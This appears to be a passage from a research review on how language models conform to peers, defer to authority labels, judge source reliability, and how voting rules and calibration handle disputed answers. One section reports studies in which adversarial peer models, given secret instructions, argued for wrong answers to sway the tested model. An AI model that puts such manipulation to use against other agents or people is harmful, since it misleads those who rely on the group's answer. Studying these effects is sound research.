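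How often models give in depends heavily on the setup. Qwen3.5-4B almost never gave in when it could see its first answer and almost always did when it couldn't. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, like the one about the Sagrada Família, but did on others, such as which country a person's birthplace is in. Adding peers didn't always make a model more likely to give in. Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time but to five only 8% of the time.

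The trace of the bridge is also fairly weak. When Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 tokens, with the earlier answer visible, retention fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models.

#### Pushing the model back towards its own answer

If the bridge still matters to the answer, strengthening it should bring the original answer back. Ni and Zou added the bridge's direction to the activations where the model begins its answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction of the original answer worked in all four models.

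The researchers chose the strength of the push after seeing the results, and the margins of error for Qwen3.6-27B's two figures meet. So only the Qwen3.5-4B result is good evidence that a model can still use the retained step.

### Why a retained premise is not yet a belief

The peers who said "Rome" never disputed that the Sagrada Família is in Spain. A model could work this out automatically while reading the question and still treat the peers' answer as correct. Ni and Zou therefore claim only that the model represents a premise of the right answer. The experiment mainly bears on use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief, and only the Qwen models showed any sign of meeting that criterion.

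The models that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer more strongly than models that had only seen the wrong answer mentioned did, though the difference was negligible in Llama. Their activations could therefore contain grounds for both answers, and the retention score doesn't show which answer the model treats as better supported.

A low retention score is just as hard to interpret. In one control, a coordinator told the models to give a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. They nearly always complied, and retention was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the others. A model can follow such an order without being persuaded, so a score near zero can't show that it has changed its mind.

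Ni and Zou also report several failures. They first tried to read the model's original answer as a multiple-choice letter, but it ranked first in only about 6% of the cases where the model gave in. That looked like real persuasion. They then ran the same kind of control, with a coordinator dictating the letter, and the method failed to find the model's own letter in any of the 1,000 cases, so it couldn't have detected dissent. They abandoned a planned test on questions about people because one of its checks had only 20 usable cases, below their minimum of 30. Their prediction that having answered before would strengthen the bridge held only for Gemma.

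The lens failed most tellingly in free debates among three copies of a model. Ni and Zou compared the accuracy of the most common stated answer with that of the most common answer according to the lens. If the lens revealed a better private judgment, its most common answer should have been more accurate. In the first round it was slightly less accurate in all four models, for example 71% against 76% in Qwen3.5-4B. However, few models gave in during these debates, so there was little hidden dissent to recover.

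### How many allies a model needs

In Asch's experiments, people followed the wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when a single ally gave the right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw seven peers' answers, without explanations, to questions it had answered correctly alone. The table shows how often the models switched to the majority's wrong answer.

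| Correct allies among seven peers | 3–4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

If a model treated each peer as equal and independent evidence, each added ally would help it resist the wrong answer, because replacing a wrong peer with a correct one shrinks the wrong answer's lead by two votes. The large models fit this pattern. The smaller ones gave in slightly more often with one ally than with none, and mostly stopped giving in only when the two sides were nearly equal or the allies outnumbered the other peers.

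Asking the models to reason before answering made the smallest ones respond more gradually to added allies. They gave in 14.3% of the time with no allies, 11.5% with three and 5.5% with five.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found a similar threshold when peers also gave reasons. On one set of questions about gender, Gemma 3 12B was right 95% of the time when two of its five peers argued for a wrong answer, 81% when three did, 35% when four did and 0% when all five did.

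A lone correct peer therefore has little influence on a small model if the prompt gives only each peer's answer. An expert in the minority would need to include some reason for the model to give the expert's answer more weight than the others.

### What a stated record is worth

One such reason is how often the source is right. Suppose that a question has $n$ options, and that a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. When the source chooses option X, the odds of X against the model's own answer should rise by a factor of

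$$\frac{r(n-1)}{1-r}$$

If a source picks X from ten options and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, its choice should multiply the odds of X over the model's own answer by 2.25 when the source is right 20% of the time, by 9 at 50% and by 81 at 90%. A model that considers its own answer 20 times as likely as X should keep it in the first two cases and switch to X in the third.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested stated records of this kind on multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. A sentence in the prompt attributed a wrong option to a source without giving an argument. The table shows how often models switched to that option after answering correctly without the sentence.

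| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" | "Most people who saw this question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% | 20.4% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the stated record roughly as the formula suggests. Qwen switched answers on more than a quarter of the questions whatever the number was, so it was apparently responding just to the presence of a claim. GPT-5.4 also barely reacted to the number, though it switched less often than Qwen.

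Every model followed an expert more often than a majority, with overall rates of 41.1% and 12.5%. The models therefore treat expert support and popularity differently when these appear in the prompt. This is reasonable, since a subject expert is more likely to be right than most people. The models' accuracy was 84.9% when the expert chose the correct option, 73.8% when a majority did, and 49.2% with no source.

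Every model followed "a subject expert" more often than a source that is right 90% of the time, although the gap is clearly larger than the margin of error only for Claude. This preference is harder to justify, because an expert with no stated record would have to be right more than 90% of the time to deserve it.

Ravikiran and Vohra avoid calling the models irrational. Nobody told the models that the claims were invented, and some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses. They also didn't measure how often models switch to the same wrong option without any source, so the smallest percentages may be noise.

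#### Professors with poor records

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of a peer's status and track record separately. Three models were shown an argument from a peer who disagreed with them. The prompt described the peer as a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by about 1.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Describing the peer as a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds by only 1.08, 1.01 and 2.2, respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

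Track record therefore mattered more than status here, whereas the word "expert" influenced Ravikiran and Vohra's models more than a good track record did. The studies used different models and wording, and Batra and colleagues compared the two extremes of track record, which makes its effect look larger. A probe on Qwen's activations distinguished professors from members of the public fairly well (AUROC 0.85), even though status hardly affected Qwen's answers. This is another case of a model representing a property without using it much.

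#### Labels with little or no information

Some labels affect models even though they are unrelated to accuracy. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2% of the time. Without labels, it followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time. When the model reasoned before answering, the rates were closer, at 8.0% for Group Blue and 4.8% for Group Green.

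A safety credential had a larger effect. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were labeled "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" in the prompt, and 6.2% when they were labeled as lacking the credential. The credential is little evidence of whether a peer can solve a logic puzzle, though an unaligned system might arguably lie. When the model and the wrong majority both had the credential, adding a correct ally without it raised conformity from 23.5% to 35.8%.

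Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, likewise report that authority labels made models more likely to choose an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also found that agreement among peers was more effective at misleading models than at correcting them.

### Knowing which source is better

In ordinary use, a model has to judge a source's reliability from its name and style, though it can also learn in training which sources to trust. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined this judgment using invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so that models couldn't rely on memory. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and told the models being tested to ignore anything untrustworthy. In one pair, the encyclopaedia gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character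 in a story recalls $9.5 billion.

The table gives error rates for four models from 2024 and 2025 when the unreliable source was fan fiction.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only the fan fiction has an answer | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose the encyclopaedia's answer over the fan fiction's | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
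| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

The reasoning models (all except GPT-4o) nearly always chose the encyclopaedia when the two sources disagreed, so they must have distinguished the sources in some way. But they used the fan fiction freely when nothing contradicted it. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini wrote while planning a summary that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme that only the story mentioned.

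Similarly, a model might identify a better-supported expert minority view when asked to compare it with the popular one, yet repeat the popular claim when that claim appears alone. The comparison also relies entirely on signs of authority. The facts were invented and the model had no other evidence to check them against, so trusting the encyclopaedia was the right response.

### One persuasive peer against a correct majority

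An expert can also be persuasive without being labeled an expert, by arguing well. Ko and colleagues showed a model the answers and reasons of five peers, some of whom had secret instructions to defend a wrong answer. They varied how capable these adversaries were without telling the model.

In one example, a transgender man had recently received a mental health diagnosis and a neighbour was supporting him. The question was who did *not* have a diagnosis. A single, more capable adversary outweighed a correct majority, and the model answered "Unknown" instead of "the neighbour".

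This was only one example, and such reversals don't seem to be common. Qwen2.5 7B answered 88.9% of questions from the same social-bias test correctly when its single adversary was another copy of itself, and 84.4% when the adversary was GPT-4o. On harder academic questions, replacing the copy with any of five other models lowered its accuracy by at most about two points. The largest drop, from 57.8% to 48.1%, came on questions about whether a task needed an external tool. A single stronger adversary hardly affected Qwen2.5 14B on any of the tests.

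More capable adversaries may have made better arguments or chosen more plausible wrong answers, so a model swayed by them made a mistake but wasn't necessarily responding to signs of authority. Length is a more superficial cue. When a lone adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on clear-cut questions about gender, but by less than two points on the academic questions. This result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer arguments can also contain more reasons.

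Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasons alone had about twice as much effect on Qwen3.5-9B as the peer's answer alone. But the model may not have checked those reasons, because it often seemed to have decided before writing any reasoning of its own. When the researchers made it answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, 65.4% of the answers it would later change had already changed to their final version. The figure was 22.3% in a control where the model reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses. The model could still have assessed the arguments while reading them.

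Models evidently respond to both evidence and signs of authority, and a cleaner test would make the two favor different answers. Researchers could invent ten-option questions that the model has no prior answer to, and state how often each source is right. By the formula above, one source that is right 90% of the time should outweigh three independent sources that are right 30% of the time, by 81 to about 57. It should lose to three independent sources that are right 50% of the time, by 81 to 729. But if those three copied their answer from one another, they count as one source, and the 90% source should win by 81 to 9. A model that weighs evidence would switch between the single source's answer and the majority's as these details changed, while one that always follows the expert or always follows the majority would not.

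## Voting rules that can side with a minority answer

Models that answer separately can't influence one another, and a voting rule can combine their answers. The usual rule picks the most common answer. This works when the models make different mistakes, but a popular misconception may lead most of them to the same mistake. A rule that picks the minority answer in such cases needs some sign that the minority is better informed.

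### Voting over one model's samples

A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers often collect many such samples and keep the most common final answer. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, write this rule as

$$a_{\text{maj}} = \arg\max_a \big|\{i : a_i = a\}\big|$$

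where $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. More samples reduce the role of luck but add no information about the question.

In the earlier example of 100 documents, a model that reproduced their frequencies would give the right answer 30% of the time. If its wrong answers were evenly scattered, the right answer would win almost every large vote, but if they were all the same, a majority vote over 25 samples would be right only about 2% of the time.

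In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events, sampling each model 25 times per question. Voting did not consistently beat a single sample. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes sampling more random, changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. This is unsurprising, since a higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens without changing their order.

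### Voting across models

Different models may have different favourite answers, so a vote across models can draw on a wider range of answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that, under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large crowd is very probably right even if its members do only slightly better than chance, provided they make their mistakes independently.

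Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, and a majority vote of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have scored about 0.98. The models' errors were not independent, however, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

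The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. But they tested only majority voting, and the 98.4% is weak evidence of knowledge. Each question had four options, so if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{15}$).

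Other studies have found shared errors outside law. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, asked three small models to judge factual claims in which a number or a name had been changed. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 3 times as often when the number was wrong, and 18 times as often when the name was wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Replacing weak voters with strong ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

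A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors of $n$ voters have an average correlation $\rho$, averaging their votes reduces noise about as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.44, this comes to two, the figure that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives for a panel of nine model judges.

Voting by other models can help even when the voters aren't fully independent. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), other models voted to choose among 12 answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Their choices did better than that model's own majority on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors, but it also finds that some shared errors remain that no such vote removes. A misconception that all the models learned from similar text would be one of these.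 *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among models from three different developers did better than simply combining their answers.

### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can overturn a majority without using anyone's track record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

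The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historically important city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% of respondents say yes, and that respondents predicted on average that 75% would. The rule chooses "no" because it received 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%.

#### Why the predictions are too high

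The example works because people who share the same background knowledge have different evidence. In a world where Philadelphia was the capital, 86% of people would say it is. In the real world only 65% do, because more people have come across evidence against it. In the example, everyone knows both percentages and initially considers the two worlds equally likely, but nobody knows which is real.

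By Bayes' rule, someone whose own evidence favours "yes" should give Philadelphia a probability of $0.86/(0.86+0.65)$, or 0.57, of being the capital. Someone whose evidence favours "no" should give it $0.14/(0.14+0.35)$, or 0.29. To predict the vote, each person averages the two percentages according to these probabilities:

$$\text{“yes” voters: } 0.57\times 86\% + 0.43\times 65\% \approx 77\%$$
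$$\text{“no” voters: } 0.29\times 86\% + 0.71\times 65\% \approx 71\%$$

Since 65% of people vote "yes", the average prediction is about 75%. This is too high because everyone gives some weight to a possible world that isn't the actual one.

The same reasoning applies to any question with two possible answers. Let $A$ be the right answer and $B$ the wrong one. Let $v$ be the share of people who vote for $A$, and $w$ the share who would do so if $B$ were right. A person who gives $A$ a probability $r$ predicts that its share will be

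$$rv + (1-r)w$$

which is less than $v$ whenever $w$ is less than $v$ and the person isn't certain of $A$. The right answer therefore beats its average prediction as long as more people vote for it when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the ratio of the two shares:

$$\frac{v}{w} = \frac{P(A\mid\text{vote for }A)\,/\,P(B\mid\text{vote for }A)}{P(A)\,/\,P(B)}$$

People vote for $A$ when their evidence makes $A$ likely enough, so $A$ is more probable given a vote for $A$ than given a vote for $B$. The initial probability $P(A)$ is an average of those two probabilities. A vote for $A$ therefore raises the odds of $A$, and the ratio is greater than one.

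Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped. In the example, "no" voters are 71% sure and "yes" voters 57% sure, but "yes" still wins by 37 points to 25. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, because the same votes and confidence levels can arise whichever answer is right.

#### What the rule needs from people

The proof assumes a very large group of ideal reasoners with independent evidence, but the rule also works under some weaker conditions, such as when people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. If everyone predicts an even split, the rule becomes a majority vote, a risk that the economist Aurélien Baillon raised in MIT's account of the work.

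The rule relies on experts predicting what non-experts will think, and doesn't favour minorities in general. Prelec acknowledged in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be badly wrong, but argued that experts can usually make this prediction. For example, a teacher who has learned that the evidence doesn't support learning styles, and who expects to be outvoted, helps the rule find the right answer.

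The rule has little room to correct errors that nearly everyone shares. In the American survey, 93% of the public accepted the learning-styles claim, so the rule would reject the claim only if people predicted, on average, that more than 93% would accept it. If they predicted 90%, the rule would confirm the misconception. It would also confirm it if the 7% who rejected the claim had no better evidence than everyone else.

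The rule needs no answer key, so in principle it also applies to questions that are still open. But it finds the answer that best fits the evidence available to the group, and that evidence may be misleading, so Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence" instead of what will happen.

### Results with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

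The rule did best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. Every question named a state's largest city, so anyone who knew the real capital could easily guess how others would go wrong. On general knowledge, it made only 14% fewer errors. The average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60% for 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies, so the rule had fewer chances to overturn the majority.

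The experts in the art study shared a bias. Gallery professionals rightly considered expensive works rare, but each applied that knowledge separately, so the vote counted it many times. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. This is encouraging for expert minority views, because a majority of experts can be wrong when they all rely on the same general expectation.

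### Why the rule does worse with language models

To use the rule with models, researchers need each model's prediction of the others' answers as well as its own answer. Ordinary classifiers can't report such predictions, so Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, trained an extra model for each classifier to predict how many of the others would agree with it on a given example. They reported better results than with majority voting.

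In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead derived the predictions from how often language models had agreed on other questions. In simulations with four models whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, the surprisingly popular rule chose the right answer on 79.9% of two-option questions, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. They suggest that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so there is less for the rule to correct.

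There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose that ten equally accurate models answer a yes-or-no question, that any two of them usually agree 80% of the time, and that seven say yes. The predicted number of "yes" votes is

$$7\times 0.8 + 3\times 0.2 = 6.2$$

which is less than seven, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. The same thing happens with any majority, because predictions based on average agreement are always closer to an even split than the vote is. This version of the rule can't detect that Philadelphia is an unusually misleading question, whereas people who know about Harrisburg can. With equally accurate models, it never overturns a majority.

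This voting rule can favour the worse models when some are more accurate than others. Ai and colleagues give an example in which two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The rule then chooses the wrong answer because agreement between the guessers is surprising, while agreement between the accurate models is predictable.

#### Two alternatives

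Their first alternative, inverse surprising popularity, reverses this effect. It compares the actual votes with those one would have predicted if each model had given a different answer. In the example with two guessers, it always picks the right answer.

The second weights each model's vote by its accuracy. A model that is right with probability $x$ on questions with $K$ options gets the weight

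$$\ln\frac{x(K-1)}{1-x}$$

A model's weight is the logarithm of the factor by which its vote should change the odds that an answer is correct, given the model's accuracy. On four-option questions, one model that is right 90% of the time narrowly outweighs two that are each right 60% of the time, but not three. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule does better than this weighting when accuracies are known and errors are independent. When accuracies are unknown, they estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree.

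The table gives the percentage of right answers for four models from different families, including GPT-4o.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two answers is preferred | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
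| MMLU questions on which at least two models chose the same wrong option | 17.2 | 18.7 | 24.8 | not reported |

The last row most closely resembles a popular misconception, and the estimated weights helped most there. But when two of four models share a wrong answer, the right answer can get at most two votes, so a majority vote can succeed only by breaking a tie. Much of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties better rather than from choosing an outnumbered model's answer. The weights also depend on each model's general accuracy, so they can't identify when a usually mediocre model is right about one disputed claim.

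#### Asking models for their predictions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran a fairer test of the original rule by asking models what share of responses would be "yes". The rule still gave no consistent improvement, whether the researchers pooled samples from one model or from all five. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the correct ones.

On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, the surprisingly *un*popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the surprise signal can favor the wrong answer. But they also report that the models' accuracy on these questions was only 5.7%, so reversing the models' answers would have been right about 94% of the time. The 80% therefore mostly reflects how misleading the questions were. On the other benchmarks, choosing the surprisingly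 unpopular answer did no better than chance.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu tested four models on 871 code-review questions and found the rule about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Liu attributes this to shared training data, which means the models' votes aren't independent evidence. Neither study shows that the rule would fail for models with different information.

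### When to override a vote

Any method that overturns majorities will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count these cases separately. Suppose that a method overrides $O$ of $N$ votes, correcting $R$ wrong answers and spoiling $D$ right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N} = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{R}{O}-\frac{D}{O}\right)$$

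The second form shows that a method can be very reliable when it intervenes and still achieve little because it rarely does.

Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 samples per vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time, so a perfect method for choosing among the samples could have added at most 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in 43% of cases.

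The researchers then collected eight more answers and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different one. When these answers came from more reasoning by the same model, they rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven had to agree. Answers from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran were more useful. Requiring five to agree corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and made 0.67 correct answers wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and made none wrong.

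A more accurate model could also correct a weaker one, but no combination clearly beat the more accurate model alone. For the weakest model, discarding its 16 answers and voting only on the stronger model's eight worked better than combining them.

The programs may have helped because running code checks a calculation in a way that another vote doesn't, though Ma and Zhang didn't isolate this effect. Documents can supply evidence about factual claims that no program can settle, such as whether learning styles exist. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges trusted references, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any of the altered claims.

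### Whether one model's samples contain an informed minority

The surprisingly popular rule works only when a minority has evidence that the majority lacks. Samples from one model come from the same parameters and prompt, and differ only because of random choices. If 35% of them deny that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those samples didn't necessarily draw on a fact unavailable to the others.

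When one model supplies both the votes and the predictions, the gap between them measures the model's error in predicting its own answers. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability $p$ and predicts, on average, that a share $q$ of its samples will say "yes". With many samples, the rule chooses "yes" if $p$ is greater than $q$. It therefore confirms the majority answer if the model underestimates its own consistency and overturns it if the model overestimates its consistency, whether or not the majority is right. If the model predicted its own answers perfectly, $p$ would equal $q$ and no answer would be surprisingly popular.

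Samples that include written reasoning come closer to meeting the rule's requirements, because one sample might mention Harrisburg and then have a fact in its context that the others lack. It could answer "no" and predict that most samples will say "yes". Ma and Zhang's results show that right answers often appear in a minority of samples, at least in mathematics, but they didn't ask for predictions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did, and they conclude that groups of models rarely contain a minority that has the right answer and predicts that it will be outvoted.

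Researchers could make samples more varied by asking for some answers in the style of a scientist and others in the style of a casual forum post. If the persona hypothesis is right, this might produce an expert answer that the plain question doesn't. But the researchers would also decide how many voters of each kind to include, so the size of the minority would reflect that decision.

Voting would be more useful if the models had access to different sources, for example if only some had the specialist literature on a question. Those models could then be a minority with better evidence, and they might be able to predict what the other models would say.

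## Calibration and pluralism when people disagree

When people disagree, developers may want a model to state how likely each answer is, or to describe the range of views, instead of using a voting rule to reduce many answers to one. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match a chosen target. The target developers choose strongly affects how much weight a well-supported minority view receives.

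### Three targets for one probability

Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", but 80% of people say "yes". Suppose also that experts write about the question more than other people do, so "yes" is the answer in only 60% of the training documents that give one. What probability should a model give to "no"?

If the target is how human opinion divides, the probability should be 0.2. If the target is text frequency, it should be 0.4. If the target is how often answers are correct, it should be as high as the model's evidence warrants, for example 0.95 if the model is right about 95% of the claims for which it has equally strong evidence. A compromise of 0.5 would meet none of these targets, and no single number meets all three.

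Over many questions, though, a model can meet two of the targets at once. Suppose that 80% of people accept each of 1,000 claims, and that 800 of the claims are true. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.8 matches opinion exactly and is perfectly calibrated for correctness, because 80% of the claims are true. But it also rates the 200 false claims as probably true.

A second model might give every claim a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, with 95% of the claims in the first group and 5% of those in the second turning out to be true. It would be as well calibrated as the first model and far more useful. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), would be about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the first model, and lower is better. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything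 beyond popularity.

### Token probabilities and belief

Researchers often treat the probability that a model gives to the token "yes" as its degree of belief. Wagner and Abend argue against this because training pushes that probability towards different targets at different stages. Pretraining pushes it towards text frequency. Later training rewards single answers, and a model gets the most reward by giving the best answer every time.

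Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most accurate way to predict each toss is to always say "heads". A model that has learned to do this gives "heads" a probability near 1, even if it represents the coin's bias correctly. Likewise, a model that is 70% sure of "no" in the example above should always answer "no". In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its pretraining probabilities. The final probability of "no" could then lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1, and it would not be a degree of belief.

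Many studies report that models' token probabilities are overconfident. Wagner and Abend expect this from a model that gives its best guess, so they don't consider it a failure of calibration. They make the same criticism of Liu and colleagues' comparison of probes with models' answers, but it applies only to the answers, because a probe's output isn't a token probability.

The argument shows that token probabilities need not equal beliefs, but the two could still be correlated. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.6 on another may well be more confident about the first.

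Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. A model that is 70% sure is then accurate when it reports 70%, so rewarding accuracy no longer distorts the number. They acknowledge that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than token probabilities. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Always Tell Me The Odds* that models also tend to repeat a few common values, such as 10% and 75%.

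To get finer estimates, Wang and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and trained models to output a special token $t_j$ for the bin containing the right probability. The estimate is an average over the bins,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j f(b_j)\,p(t_j \mid x)$$

where $f(b_j)$ is the value that represents bin $j$ and $x$ is the text. This does use token probabilities, but each token stands for a probability rather than an answer. However, some of the training labels were people's judgements of how likely a statement was, so they could pass on shared misconceptions as other human labels do.

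### Scoring models against human opinion

Other researchers want models to match opinion. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) cites an American survey on whether a person must believe in God to be good, in which 54.8% considered belief important and 45.2% did not. A model that always answers "important" agrees with the majority but ignores nearly half the respondents, so the paper recommends scoring models against the whole split. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) suggests that a model that matched Californians' political views could forecast a ballot measure without much polling. One of its tests uses *Family Feud*, a television game in which contestants guess the most common answers to a survey, so the popular answer is correct by definition.

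This disagreement is partly about which questions to ask. The survey question about God has no agreed right answer, and a pollster wants to know how opinion is split. On a question like the one in the opening example, the same scoring method would reward a model for giving the wrong answer 80% of the time. It would be safer to ask the model to describe the split in words, because its answer could also point out that most people are wrong.

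Sampling a model many times doesn't avoid Wagner and Abend's objection. Nguyen and colleagues treat repeated answers from one model as a simulated crowd, and assume that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely the model is to accept it. The crowd's share of "yes" answers only reflects the probability of the token "yes", as it does when voting over one model's samples.

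#### How well models match

Early attempts to read opinions from token probabilities gave unreliable results. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the order of the answer options dominated models' responses to a major American survey. Even after a correction for order, the responses didn't resemble those of any human population. Models appeared to agree most with whichever groups had evenly divided answers, so apparent agreement with a group was little evidence of a model's opinions.

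Asking a model directly for a group's distribution of answers works better than having it play individual members. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 political questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they had GPT-4o mini play a member of the group 20 times, then separately asked it to state the group's distribution of answers. The stated distribution was closer to the real one in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. The simulated people agreed with one another far too much, while the stated distributions were slightly too spread out.

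This supports Wagner and Abend's recommendation, since the model evidently had information about disagreement that its sampled answers didn't show. The survey came out before the model's training ended, so the training data may have included some of the results, but that wouldn't explain why one way of asking worked better than the other.

Models match human disagreement less well when they aren't asked about it. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each, and compared the results with human labels. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It averaged 0.45 to 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for a much smaller model trained on the same kind of labels. How much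 the models' answers varied on a comment correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed about it (0.20 to 0.24).

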